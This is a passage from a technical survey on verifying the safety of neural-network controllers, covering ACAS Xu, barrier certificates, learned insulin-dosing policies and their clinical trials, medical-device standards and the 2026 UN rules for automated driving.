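Suppose 70% of missions start in front of the cage, 25% off to one side and 5% close to its edge, and the checks give failure probabilities of 0, 0.04 and 0.5. The total failure probability is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.035. If the shares at another site are 60%, 25% and 15%, the total rises to 0.085, and nobody has to repeat the reachability analysis. This is an advantage over a simple count of failures, which mixes the policy's behaviour with one site's conditions.

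The overall figure is still an estimate, because Dong and colleagues could not check every possible start. They checked 500 and used the centre of each region to represent the rest. Even if all 500 had been provably safe and drawn at random from real missions, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe starts would still be 0.6%. Each proof covers a whole box of positions, which makes each sample more informative, but 500 is still a small sample.

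In simulation, their method gave a higher failure probability than Monte Carlo testing, as expected, because it counts near misses as failures. They describe the policy's reliability as low and attribute this to training that rewarded fast docking and ignored safety. To avoid crashing the real robot into the cage in the water tank, they started it only from positions that the analysis had found safe. A successful docking there shows that the method can run alongside real hardware, but not how often the robot would fail or whether the rejected starting positions were dangerous.

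### Forty-five networks for avoiding aircraft

Much of the early research on verifying neural networks used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original version looks up its advice in tables that take up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposed replacement made up of 45 neural networks that approximate the tables in about three megabytes. They advise the drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or report that there is no conflict. The networks learned by copying the tables rather than by trial and error, but they do the same job as a learned policy.

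*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons in six layers, against ten standard properties. One property is that the network should advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Such properties are convenient for comparing verification programs, but each concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could satisfy all ten and still steer a drone into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns.

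*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) analysed the aircraft's motion as well as the networks, and proved that two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS X designs were safe. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) showed that an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks was unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to find starting positions that could lead to them. Replacing the tables with networks that closely approximated them had introduced failures that checks on single pieces of advice were not designed to find.

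This year's international competition for verification programs still included ACAS Xu among its test problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 programs, and they describe neural network verification as an open problem.

### Certificates that cover every future step

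Following a system forward step by step gives a bound only up to some time horizon. A *certificate* removes this limit by reducing the proof to a condition on a single step. For a system without randomness, the certificate can be a *barrier function*, which is negative at every failure state and non-negative at every allowed starting state. If no single step can take the system from a non-negative value to a negative one, the system can never fail.

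For a system with random faults, the equivalent is a *supermartingale*: a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 at every failure state, and on average does not increase from one step to the next. If V starts at 0.03, its average over all runs is at most 0.03 when they end. Each failed run ends with V at least 1, and V is never negative in the others, so at most 3% of runs can fail.

The drone beside the tree has a simple certificate:

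V(d) = exp(−3.5(d − 1)).

At less than 1 metre this is above 1, as required. On average, each step multiplies V by

0.9 × exp(−3.5 × 0.5) + 0.1 × exp(3.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.97,

so V shrinks. From 2 metres away, the probability of *ever* failing is therefore at most exp(−3.5), or 3.0%. The three-region model gives a bound of 61% after only 20 steps from the same place. (This policy does nothing but retreat from trees, so it would deliver few parcels.)

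For most real systems, nobody can guess the right formula, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the certificate. A verifier then checks the one-step condition over the whole region. If it finds a state that breaks the condition, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proposes using a value function, which the critic estimates in reinforcement learning, as the certificate. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) focuses on the checking step for barrier functions.

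The checking step is essential. In one experiment in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), an unverified learned barrier function overrode a vehicle's controller whenever an action appeared unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. The researchers proved that a different controller was safe from every starting point in the same region.

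### The largest systems verified so far

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification programs on 12 standard problems in which a neural network controls a simulated machine. The paper's own program, CLIPPER, did best. It splits regions of the machine's state and of the network's internal values in the same search.

| Problem | Dimensions | Steps | CLIPPER's result | Time |
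| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved safe | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved safe | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved safe | 79 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Computed the reachable states, but the requirement is false | 14.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No result | – |

This is rapid progress, since an older program took four and a half hours on the unicycle. But the largest systems with a proved requirement have only six dimensions, and none of the six programs could handle the quadrotor. Describing the joints and body of a four-legged robot such as the Go2 takes 36 numbers, and its feet repeatedly strike the ground, which makes its motion harder to bound.

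Some results for larger systems depend on making the problem easier to verify. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes reachable states for systems with up to 72 dimensions, partly by training networks whose behaviour is easy to bound. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) reports results for more than 800 dimensions, but it verifies a set of simple linear controllers that serve as a runtime shield, not the neural network. The method also requires the machine itself to follow linear equations. It may still be the better approach for a developer who needs a safe machine more than a proof about a particular network.

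### A proof about a model

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove something about a set of equations, which may not describe the real machine accurately. If the drone starts 7 metres from the tree, its certificate proves that the probability of ever failing is at most 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Supporting that bound by testing would take about four billion flights without a failure. But the proof assumes that each command fails independently of the others. If a loose connector blocked every command, the wind would bring the drone within 1 metre of the tree in 11 steps. If that happened on one flight in a million, the true failure probability would be more than 1,000 times the proved bound.

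Real machines depart from their equations, which is why the conventional quadrotor controller that Curcio and colleagues tested failed in the wind despite its mathematical guarantee. The equations can also leave out what happens between time steps. Akinwande and colleagues check safety only at discrete times, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so it could hit a thin branch between two checks.

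Defenders of formal proofs can reply that tests run in a simulator have the same weakness, since the simulator is also a set of equations. A proof at least covers every state in the model, not just those that happen to come up in a test. A proof can also allow for some error in the equations. Suppose the wind can carry the drone up to 0.7 metres closer when a command fails, and a working push gains as little as 0.4 metres. Changing the 3.5 in the certificate to 2.75 makes it valid again, and the limit from 2 metres away rises from 3.0% to 6.4%. The new limit holds for any pattern of wind within that range, so nobody has to estimate how often each wind speed occurs.

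The reply is strongest where engineers can measure the proof's assumptions. They can test whether about one command in ten fails by sending a few hundred commands, far fewer than the number of flights needed to observe a rare crash. The reply is weaker for faults like the loose connector, which are as hard to find by testing as the crashes they cause.

Cameras are especially difficult to model because no simple equation gives the image a camera will produce on a particular road in particular weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied an emergency-braking policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. They replaced the camera with a small neural network that generates an image from the car's state and from physical conditions such as lighting. The proof covers every combination of these conditions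 within their stated ranges.

For a colour camera, Akinwande and colleagues' method resolved over 80% of the possible starting states, meaning that it either proved a small region safe or found a crash in it. On an earlier greyscale version, which used a different image generator, it resolved all of them, including the 38% that the previous best method had left unresolved. These percentages can therefore include starts that lead to a crash. They also describe the car with a simulated camera, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the real car only as far as the generated images are faithful.

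*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines reachability analysis with statistical bounds that hold for any distribution. The researchers tested the method on simulated aircraft landings, simulated lane following and a miniature car on a physical track. The statistical part makes the guarantee less dependent on a perfect model of the camera, but it also brings back the need for test conditions that represent real use.

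## Insulin dosing: from simulated patients to the hospital ward

A proof about a controller requires equations for the system it controls, and these are harder to write for a person with diabetes than for a pendulum. The effect of the same insulin dose varies between people and, in the same person, from day to day. Developers of learned insulin controllers therefore test them on simulated patients and old hospital records, and occasionally on real patients.

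### Why insulin is hard to control

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, so they inject it or wear a pump. People with type 2 diabetes respond to it poorly, and some also need injections. The usual target is a blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L).

An *artificial pancreas* connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. Its main difficulty is delay. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that rapid-acting insulin under the skin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The sensor also lags, because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells rather than in the blood.

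Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. If the level is 220 and the target is 140, the right dose is two units. Half an hour later the level has barely moved, so a controller that ignores insulin's delayed effect gives two more. The four units lower glucose by 160 mg/dL, to 60, which is too low.

Meals are the largest disturbance. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, compare their controller with a standard regimen based on D, the patient's total daily insulin. The regimen gives one unit for every 500/D grams of carbohydrate and assumes that each unit lowers glucose by 1,800/D mg/dL. By these rules, if a patient took the dose for an 80-gram lunch and then missed the meal, glucose would fall by 80 × 1,800/500 = 288 mg/dL whatever the value of D, a drop that could be fatal.

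A fully automatic controller avoids this mistake because it needs no meal reports, but it can respond only after glucose starts to rise. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a human trial of two conventional controllers. After an unannounced 65-gram meal, glucose was 181 mg/dL with the predictive controller and 220 mg/dL with the purely reactive one.

High glucose does most of its damage over years, though a very high level can become an emergency. Low glucose (*hypoglycaemia*) can cause confusion, seizures and coma, and Huang and colleagues note that a severe episode can kill within six hours.

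### What the rules require of the software

Medical device rules have no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer has to list the hazards, estimate and reduce each risk, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. The standard gives no numerical limits, so the manufacturer also decides how much risk is acceptable. Among the ways to reduce risk, the standard ranks safer design first, followed by protective measures such as a dose limit, and then warnings and training.

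Engineers often estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability of a failure by the probability that the failure causes harm. If a controller gives an overdose on one day in 1,000, and one overdose in 50 leads to a coma, the risk of a coma is one in 50,000 per day. Engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often software fails, so IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume a failure probability of 1 when they decide how rigorous the software's development must be.

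Under the 2015 amendment, the software's class depends on the worst harm its failure could cause despite protective measures outside the software. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause death or serious injury. Higher classes need more detailed design documents and more testing. An insulin controller would normally be class C, unless something else restricts the dose, such as a separate program, a hardware limit or a doctor who confirms each injection.

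A low failure rate in simulation therefore does not move a policy into a lower safety class. As in aviation, a rigorous development process takes the place of a measured failure rate, and neural networks fit that process just as badly here.

IEC 60601-1-10 covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. The standard requires manufacturers to specify how the controller responds to disturbances, such as a meal, and what the device falls back to when part of the control loop fails. Stopping insulin is not a safe fallback for long, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become dangerously ill within hours.

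In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates *interoperable automated glycemic controllers*, programs that can direct pumps and sensors from different makers. Its *special controls*, which every such device must meet, require clinical data that represent the intended patients and situations. The manufacturer must also show that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact with each other, and trace every hazard to a tested safeguard. The FDA can require more data after approval to look for rare harms. The controls set no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia.

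The FDA requires tests of the sensors to show with 95% confidence that, for readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70% are within 15% of the true value and more than 99% are within 40%. These limits are easy to check because a sensor study produces thousands of readings. But severe hypoglycaemia is so rare that a whole trial may not include a case.

### A limiter between the policy and the pump

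Developers can get credit under IEC 62304 for safeguards outside the software, which makes a runtime shield between the policy and the pump attractive. Two recent artificial-pancreas designs include a similar safeguard. Both teams trained policies with PPO and tested them in Simglucose, an open-source version of a patient simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal tests.

The simpler design comes from Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. Their safety module multiplies the policy's dose by a factor that depends on the latest glucose reading g and the one before it:

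factor = k × (g / 112.5) × (g / g_previous)².

Here k reduces doses to 80% in the evening and 60% in the early hours. The ideal glucose level is 112.5 mg/dL. If glucose is below 80 mg/dL, the factor is zero and the pump stops.

During the day, the module multiplies the dose by 0.72 when glucose falls from 95 to 90 mg/dL and by 1.97 when it rises from 190 to 200. It can therefore increase doses as well as reduce them, and a sensor that read too high would cause it to add insulin. Stopping the pump at 80 mg/dL does not remove insulin already under the skin. If one unit is still active in the patient described above, glucose will fall to about 40 mg/dL unless the patient eats.

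Zhao and colleagues tested the controller on 30 virtual patients for ten days each. Median time in the target glucose range was 87%, and glucose never fell below 50 mg/dL, their threshold for severe hypoglycaemia. They report no runs without the safety module, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

Even if all 300 simulated days count as independent, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a severe episode on up to 1% of days, or more than three a year. The training program also used over 4,000 simulated days to produce a separate policy for each patient. The test therefore covered 30 policies for ten days each, and a 31st patient would receive an untested policy.

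### Looking half an hour ahead

Huang and colleagues' limiter forecasts glucose with a second neural network, which learns from the data that the policy generates during training. Before each dose, the program simulates 30 sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes. It discards every sequence in which predicted glucose falls below a cut-off, which the paper gives as 54 mg/dL in one place and 70 in another. It then picks the remaining sequence with the highest reward and gives its first dose. If none remain, the program adjusts the policy's dose with a formula much like Zhao's, and stops insulin when glucose is below 54 mg/dL.

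Thirty minutes is too short a forecast to show whether a dose is safe. Insulin's effect peaks after one to two hours, so a dose that will cause a dangerous low after 90 minutes can easily pass the check. The forecasts are also imprecise, since the limiter turns on once their typical error falls to 15 mg/dL. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a forecast of 69 mg/dL would mean a true value below 54 mg/dL about 16% of the time.

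Huang and colleagues simulated 100 days for each of ten adults and ten children. The table gives the share of time in each glucose range. The standard regimen has an advantage because it receives the carbohydrate content of each meal in advance.

| Virtual patients | Method | Below 54 mg/dL | 54–70 | 70–180 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | Standard regimen | 0.09% | 0.86% | 69.85% |
| Adults | Policy alone | 0.11% | 1.32% | 69.97% |
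| Adults | Policy with forecasts and limiter | 0.10% | 1.52% | 72.51% |
| Children | Standard regimen | 1.94% | 6.01% | 66.47% |
| Children | Policy alone | 0.29% | 3.22% | 53.17% |
| Children | Policy with forecasts and limiter | 0.19% | 3.02% | 55.21% |

For adults, the extra components hardly changed the time below 54 mg/dL, and time below 70 mg/dL rose slightly, from 1.43% to 1.62%. The main benefit was less time with high glucose. That benefit is uncertain because the full system's percentages for adults, including the high ranges, add up to only 98%. The missing 2% is almost as large as the reported 2.54-point gain in time in the target range.

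The comparison also can't isolate the limiter's effect, because the full system differs from the plain policy in its planning and training too. A fair test would keep the trained policy fixed and switch only the limiter on and off.

Simulated children treated by Huang and colleagues' system spent only a tenth as much time below 54 mg/dL as those on the standard regimen, although Huang and colleagues describe the system as worse for children on every measure. The children spent far more time with very high glucose, so the policy was probably giving them too little insulin.

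The share of time spent with low blood glucose also isn't a failure probability, because it doesn't show how many episodes occurred or how long each lasted. Over 1,000 simulated days for adults, 0.10% of the time is 24 hours. That could be 48 half-hour episodes, or about one every three weeks per patient, or it could be six four-hour episodes, which would be much more dangerous.

### When the policy and the limiter fail together

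It is tempting to multiply two failure probabilities. If the policy proposes a dangerous dose on one day in 100, and the limiter misses one dangerous dose in 100, a dangerous dose seems to reach the patient on one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(limiter fails, given that the policy has failed).

The second factor equals the limiter's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent. In both designs, the policy and the limiter read the same glucose sensor. Suppose the sensor shows 82 mg/dL when true glucose is 65, an error that the FDA's accuracy rule permits for some readings. The policy may then give insulin, and Zhao's module won't stop the pump.

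Suppose a tenth of the policy's dangerous doses come from sensor errors that also fool the limiter. The combined probability is then

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109,

or once in about two and a half years. The limiter still catches 99% of all the other dangerous doses, but the patient's risk is 11 times the simple product.

Another weakness of Huang's design is that the forecasting network learns from the situations the policy encountered in training, so its forecasts are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is also most likely to be wrong.

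A separate sensor would make the two failures less dependent. Testers can also measure the second factor, the limiter's miss rate, by collecting cases in which the policy proposes a dangerous dose, including cases with sensor faults, and counting how many the limiter stops. If it stopped all 299 of 299 independent cases, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate is no more than 1%. By comparison, showing that the whole system fails no more than once in 10,000 days would take about 30,000 days without a failure. However, the test cases would have to represent the policy's real mistakes, which are hard to collect when the policy is good.

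*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield with a mathematical guarantee. It allots a small part of the permitted risk to each decision. With a risk limit of one in 10,000 per day and 288 decisions a day, each decision could add about 3.5 in ten million. The shield allows an action only if a backup policy could still keep the remaining risk within its allotment. The guarantee assumes that the risk estimates are correct and that the backup policy is safe from every starting state. An insulin pump has a weak backup, because once too much insulin is active, no pump setting will raise the patient's glucose.

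### Judging a policy from old records

Simulated patients are only as realistic as the simulator, so some researchers train and test on hospital records. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed a policy called GLUCOSE to set hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*). They trained it on records from 5,228 patients and tested it on records from 920 patients at the same hospital and 649 at other hospitals.

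This is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from what clinicians did and never tries a dose itself. The training method penalizes doses that are unlike those in the records, and it estimates the whole range of possible outcomes for each dose as well as the average. Doses can't exceed 10 units an hour.

To estimate how well GLUCOSE would have done, Desman and colleagues used *fitted Q evaluation*. A neural network learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward if a patient in condition s gets dose a now and GLUCOSE chooses every later dose. Training adjusts the network until, on average,

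Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the reward in the next hour, s′ is the patient's condition after that hour, and π(s′) is the dose GLUCOSE would then choose. The discount γ is 0.67, so the estimate mainly covers the next three hours.

The records contain s, a, r and s′, but often no patient in a condition like s′ who received the dose π(s′). The network then has to estimate the outcome from patients who received other doses. Clinicians gave the exact dose GLUCOSE recommended only 27.3% of the time in the first hospital and 20.3% in the others. If matches were independent from hour to hour, three in a row would occur about 2% of the time in the first hospital, and a full day of matches would essentially never occur.

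In the first hospital, the estimated return was 0.0 for GLUCOSE and −1.29 for the clinicians. In the others it was −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians, so the advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39. Some of the drop is probably due to how Desman and colleagues chose the policy. They trained 200 policies and kept the one with the best result on the 920 test patients, so that result partly reflects luck and the figure from the other hospitals is fairer.

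Neither figure measures how often GLUCOSE would cause hypoglycaemia. Apart from a small deduction for large doses, the reward is −1 whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL or at least 220 mg/dL. A reading of 30, which could be fatal, gets the same reward as a reading of 69 or 220. A policy could therefore improve its score by preventing many highs while causing a few more severe lows.

Desman and colleagues also found that patients spent the most time in the target range when clinicians' doses matched GLUCOSE's. This is weak evidence that the recommended doses are better. Patients with steady glucose would do well anyway, and because they need little insulin, the clinicians' doses and the policy's would both tend to be low.

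In the first hospital, the largest disagreements occurred at an average glucose of 142 mg/dL, where clinicians gave 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The smaller dose may well be safer, but the clinicians may have known something missing from the records, and nobody knows how those patients' glucose would have responded to 1.8 units.

Specialists reviewed 20 cases without knowing who had chosen the doses, and rated GLUCOSE's doses at least as highly as those of experienced intensive-care doctors. This kind of review is useful for catching obvious mistakes, but 20 cases are too few to reveal rare ones. Under ordinary care, 7.6% of the patients in the first hospital had at least one blood glucose reading below 70 mg/dL. If a policy halved that rate, a randomized trial would need about 580 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Desman and colleagues propose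 first running GLUCOSE silently alongside normal care, then testing it in a clinical trial.

### RL-DITR, stage by stage

One reinforcement learning system has already gone from records to treating patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, developed RL-DITR to recommend insulin injections for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. They tested it in stages:

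| Stage | Patients | Who chose the treatment | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development on records | 12,981 | Physicians, in the past | Errors in predicted glucose and doses |
| Comparison with physicians | 40, then 45 | Physicians, in the past | Specialists' opinions of the doses |
| Use on the ward | 20 | Physicians, who could adopt the recommendation | Ratings and adoption |
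| Clinical trial | 16 | RL-DITR, unless a physician rejected the dose | Glucose levels and harms |

RL-DITR starts with a *patient model*, a neural network that learns from the records how glucose responds to treatment. The model divides each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. From the patient's history and a proposed dose, it predicts the patient's condition in the next period, then uses that prediction to predict the period after it. The policy trains on this model, much as a drone policy trains in a simulator. Training also rewards the policy for staying close to what physicians prescribed, which discourages it from exploiting errors in the model. To plan a day's doses, the program compares possible sequences and keeps the ten most promising at each step.

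The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, and by 2.28 in another hospital. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If the model predicts a healthy 6.0 but overestimates by the average error, the true level is just below 3.9, which is hypoglycaemia. The model may be accurate enough to train the policy to adjust doses in the right direction, but it isn't accurate enough to establish that a particular dose is safe.

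In the next stage, 15 physicians and RL-DITR each recommended doses for the same 40 patients, and three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each injection. RL-DITR's doses differed from the reference by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. For patients from another hospital, the specialists compared RL-DITR's plans with the original physicians' without knowing which was which, and preferred RL-DITR's in about 65% of comparisons.

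These results are encouraging about typical doses, but an average error can hide a rare overdose. A system that matched the reference 29 times and then gave 35 units too many would have an average error of 1.17 units. The program could recommend up to 40 units at a time.

When physicians first used RL-DITR on the ward, they rated about 70% of its plans acceptable. At a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of its plans, and the adoption rate had risen by almost a third. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. Greater trust helps acceptance, but it could make the system less safe because the physicians were the safeguard against a bad dose.

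### Sixteen patients without a severe episode

The trial took place at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai in 2022. Sixteen patients received doses from RL-DITR for up to five days. Their mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

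The trial had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve because they eat regular meals and someone adjusts their insulin. In planning the trial, Wang and colleagues assumed that treatment by clinicians would lower mean glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from about 11, and it fell by the same amount with RL-DITR. The result is consistent with RL-DITR being as good as a physician, but doesn't show that it is better.

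With no severe episodes in 16 patients, the formula for clean runs gives an upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17%

per patient, at 95% confidence. If the true risk were one patient in six, a trial this size would still finish without a severe episode about 5% of the time. Supporting a limit of 1% would take 299 patients without an episode. This is no criticism of the trial, which Wang and colleagues designed to find out whether the system was workable and could lower glucose. It is a reason not to read "no severe hypoglycaemia" as "safe".

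Wang and colleagues counted an episode as severe if glucose fell below 2.2 mmol/L (40 mg/dL) or the patient needed another person's help. An episode in which glucose fell to 45 mg/dL and the patient recovered alone would count as severe in both of the artificial-pancreas studies but not in this trial.

The 17% bound also applies to RL-DITR combined with physician review. The physician in charge confirmed the treatment twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, and nobody knows what the rejected doses would have done. If even one would have caused a severe episode, the policy alone is more dangerous than it appeared in the trial. A hospital that removed the physician's check to save time would be using a system the trial did not test.

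Physicians are not a fully independent safeguard either, because in the trial they and RL-DITR relied on the same seven finger-prick readings a day. The patients also wore continuous sensors, but the researchers left the alarms off and did not use the readings to guide treatment. Both the physicians and RL-DITR could therefore miss low blood glucose between bedtime and breakfast.

The patients ate standard meals, had no scheduled exercise and did not change their other diabetes drugs. The trial excluded people with planned surgery and several serious conditions. These precautions are sensible in a first trial, but they restrict the trial's operational design domain to a quiet hospital ward. Wang and colleagues say that use outside hospital would have to account for varying diets and physical activity.

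### Neural networks that did not learn by trial and error

Newer human trials of "AI" insulin controllers do not necessarily test reinforcement learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues discuss one neural-network controller alongside reinforcement learning, but its developers trained it to reproduce the decisions of an existing predictive controller. In a small randomized trial, patients used both controllers, and their glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% and 1.8% of the time, respectively. The network needed a sixth of the computation, which could help on a small wearable device.

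A network that copies a controller is easier to check than one that learns by trial and error, because testers can give the network and the original controller the same inputs and look for differences in dose, without involving a patient. A policy like Zhao's or GLUCOSE has no original to compare with. Testers of a copy would still have to search widely, because even a close copy can fail in new ways, as with ACAS Xu.

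Conventional controllers also have much stronger clinical evidence. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite an analysis of 28 randomized trials of commercial systems, all in people with type 1 diabetes. The systems reduced time with low glucose and had similar rates of severe hypoglycaemia. Most of these systems still require patients to announce meals, and the main attraction of learned controllers is removing that burden.

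### Changing an approved policy

A hospital that adopted a system like RL-DITR would probably want to retrain it on data from its own patients. Normally, a US manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device has to apply to the FDA again. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get permission for specified changes in advance. The FDA issued the current final version of its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

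A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, the methods for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they might interact. For an insulin policy, the plan might allow retraining on records from a new hospital, provided the inputs and maximum dose stay the same. The manufacturer would have to set the test data and pass mark beforehand and state what happens if the new version fails. If it passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Extending the system from hospital wards to home use would fall outside the plan because that changes what the device is for.

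How much protection this gives depends on the pass mark. A manufacturer could easily check that a retrained policy's average dose error is still below 1.2 units, but that check would not detect a rare overdose. Requiring a new trial of 299 patients for every update would defeat the purpose of the plan. A practical plan might combine a large set of recorded and simulated emergencies with a fixed dose limit outside the policy and close monitoring after release. The question of whether any evidence from the old version still counts also arises when driverless cars receive new software.

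The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers their whole life from design to monitoring, has been in draft since January 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October the FDA moved it to its top priorities for the following 12 months. Until the guidance is final, manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers are likely to ask for, but it doesn't bind them or the FDA.

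## The 2026 United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

The first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles require the manufacturer to present a safety case and submit to audits. As with the rules for insulin controllers, they set no maximum failure rate. A manufacturer can include a failure probability in the safety case, and for rare accidents it would be hard to make a convincing case without one.

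### One set of requirements, two treaties

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that meets in Geneva, adopted rules for *automated driving systems*, the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within an ODD. The rules cover both fully driverless vehicles and those in which a person must take over when asked, but not driver-assistance systems. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum held two votes on identical requirements because some countries belong to one treaty, some to another, and some to both.

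| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of members | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, Canada, China |
| Legal effect | Binds members that don't opt out | None until a country writes it into national law |
| Approval in one country counts in the others | Yes | No |
| Start | About 30 January 2027 | Depends on each country |

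Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. With 62 members, 13 would have to object. This seems unlikely, since more than half took part in the June vote and all of those voted in favour. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which the notice rules out for this regulation.)

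The US voted for the technical regulation but may never apply it. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that a country can tell the forum in writing that it can't adopt the text. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, says the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

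### A careful driver as the benchmark

An automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). This standard should be stricter than matching the average driver, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But nobody records a separate crash rate for competent and careful drivers.

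Proposed guidance, summarized on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lets manufacturers choose the benchmark for their system. They may compare it with a model of a reference driver or with a list of good driving behaviours, and no method counts as better than another.

The choice of model driver can decide whether a collision counts against the system. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops after 24.2 metres. One who brakes equally hard but reacts in one second hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A manufacturer that picks the slower-reacting model could say that a careful human would not have avoided the collision.

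The driving requirements contain no numbers. Sidley quotes one from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this requires a failure probability of zero, which testing cannot establish. A proposal from the engineering association SAE turns the requirement into a procedure (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If a vehicle collides during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show before approval how it has dealt with the problem.

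### The EU's one death in ten million hours

The EU already had rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, using accident data where available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but left the definition and the acceptance criteria unchanged.

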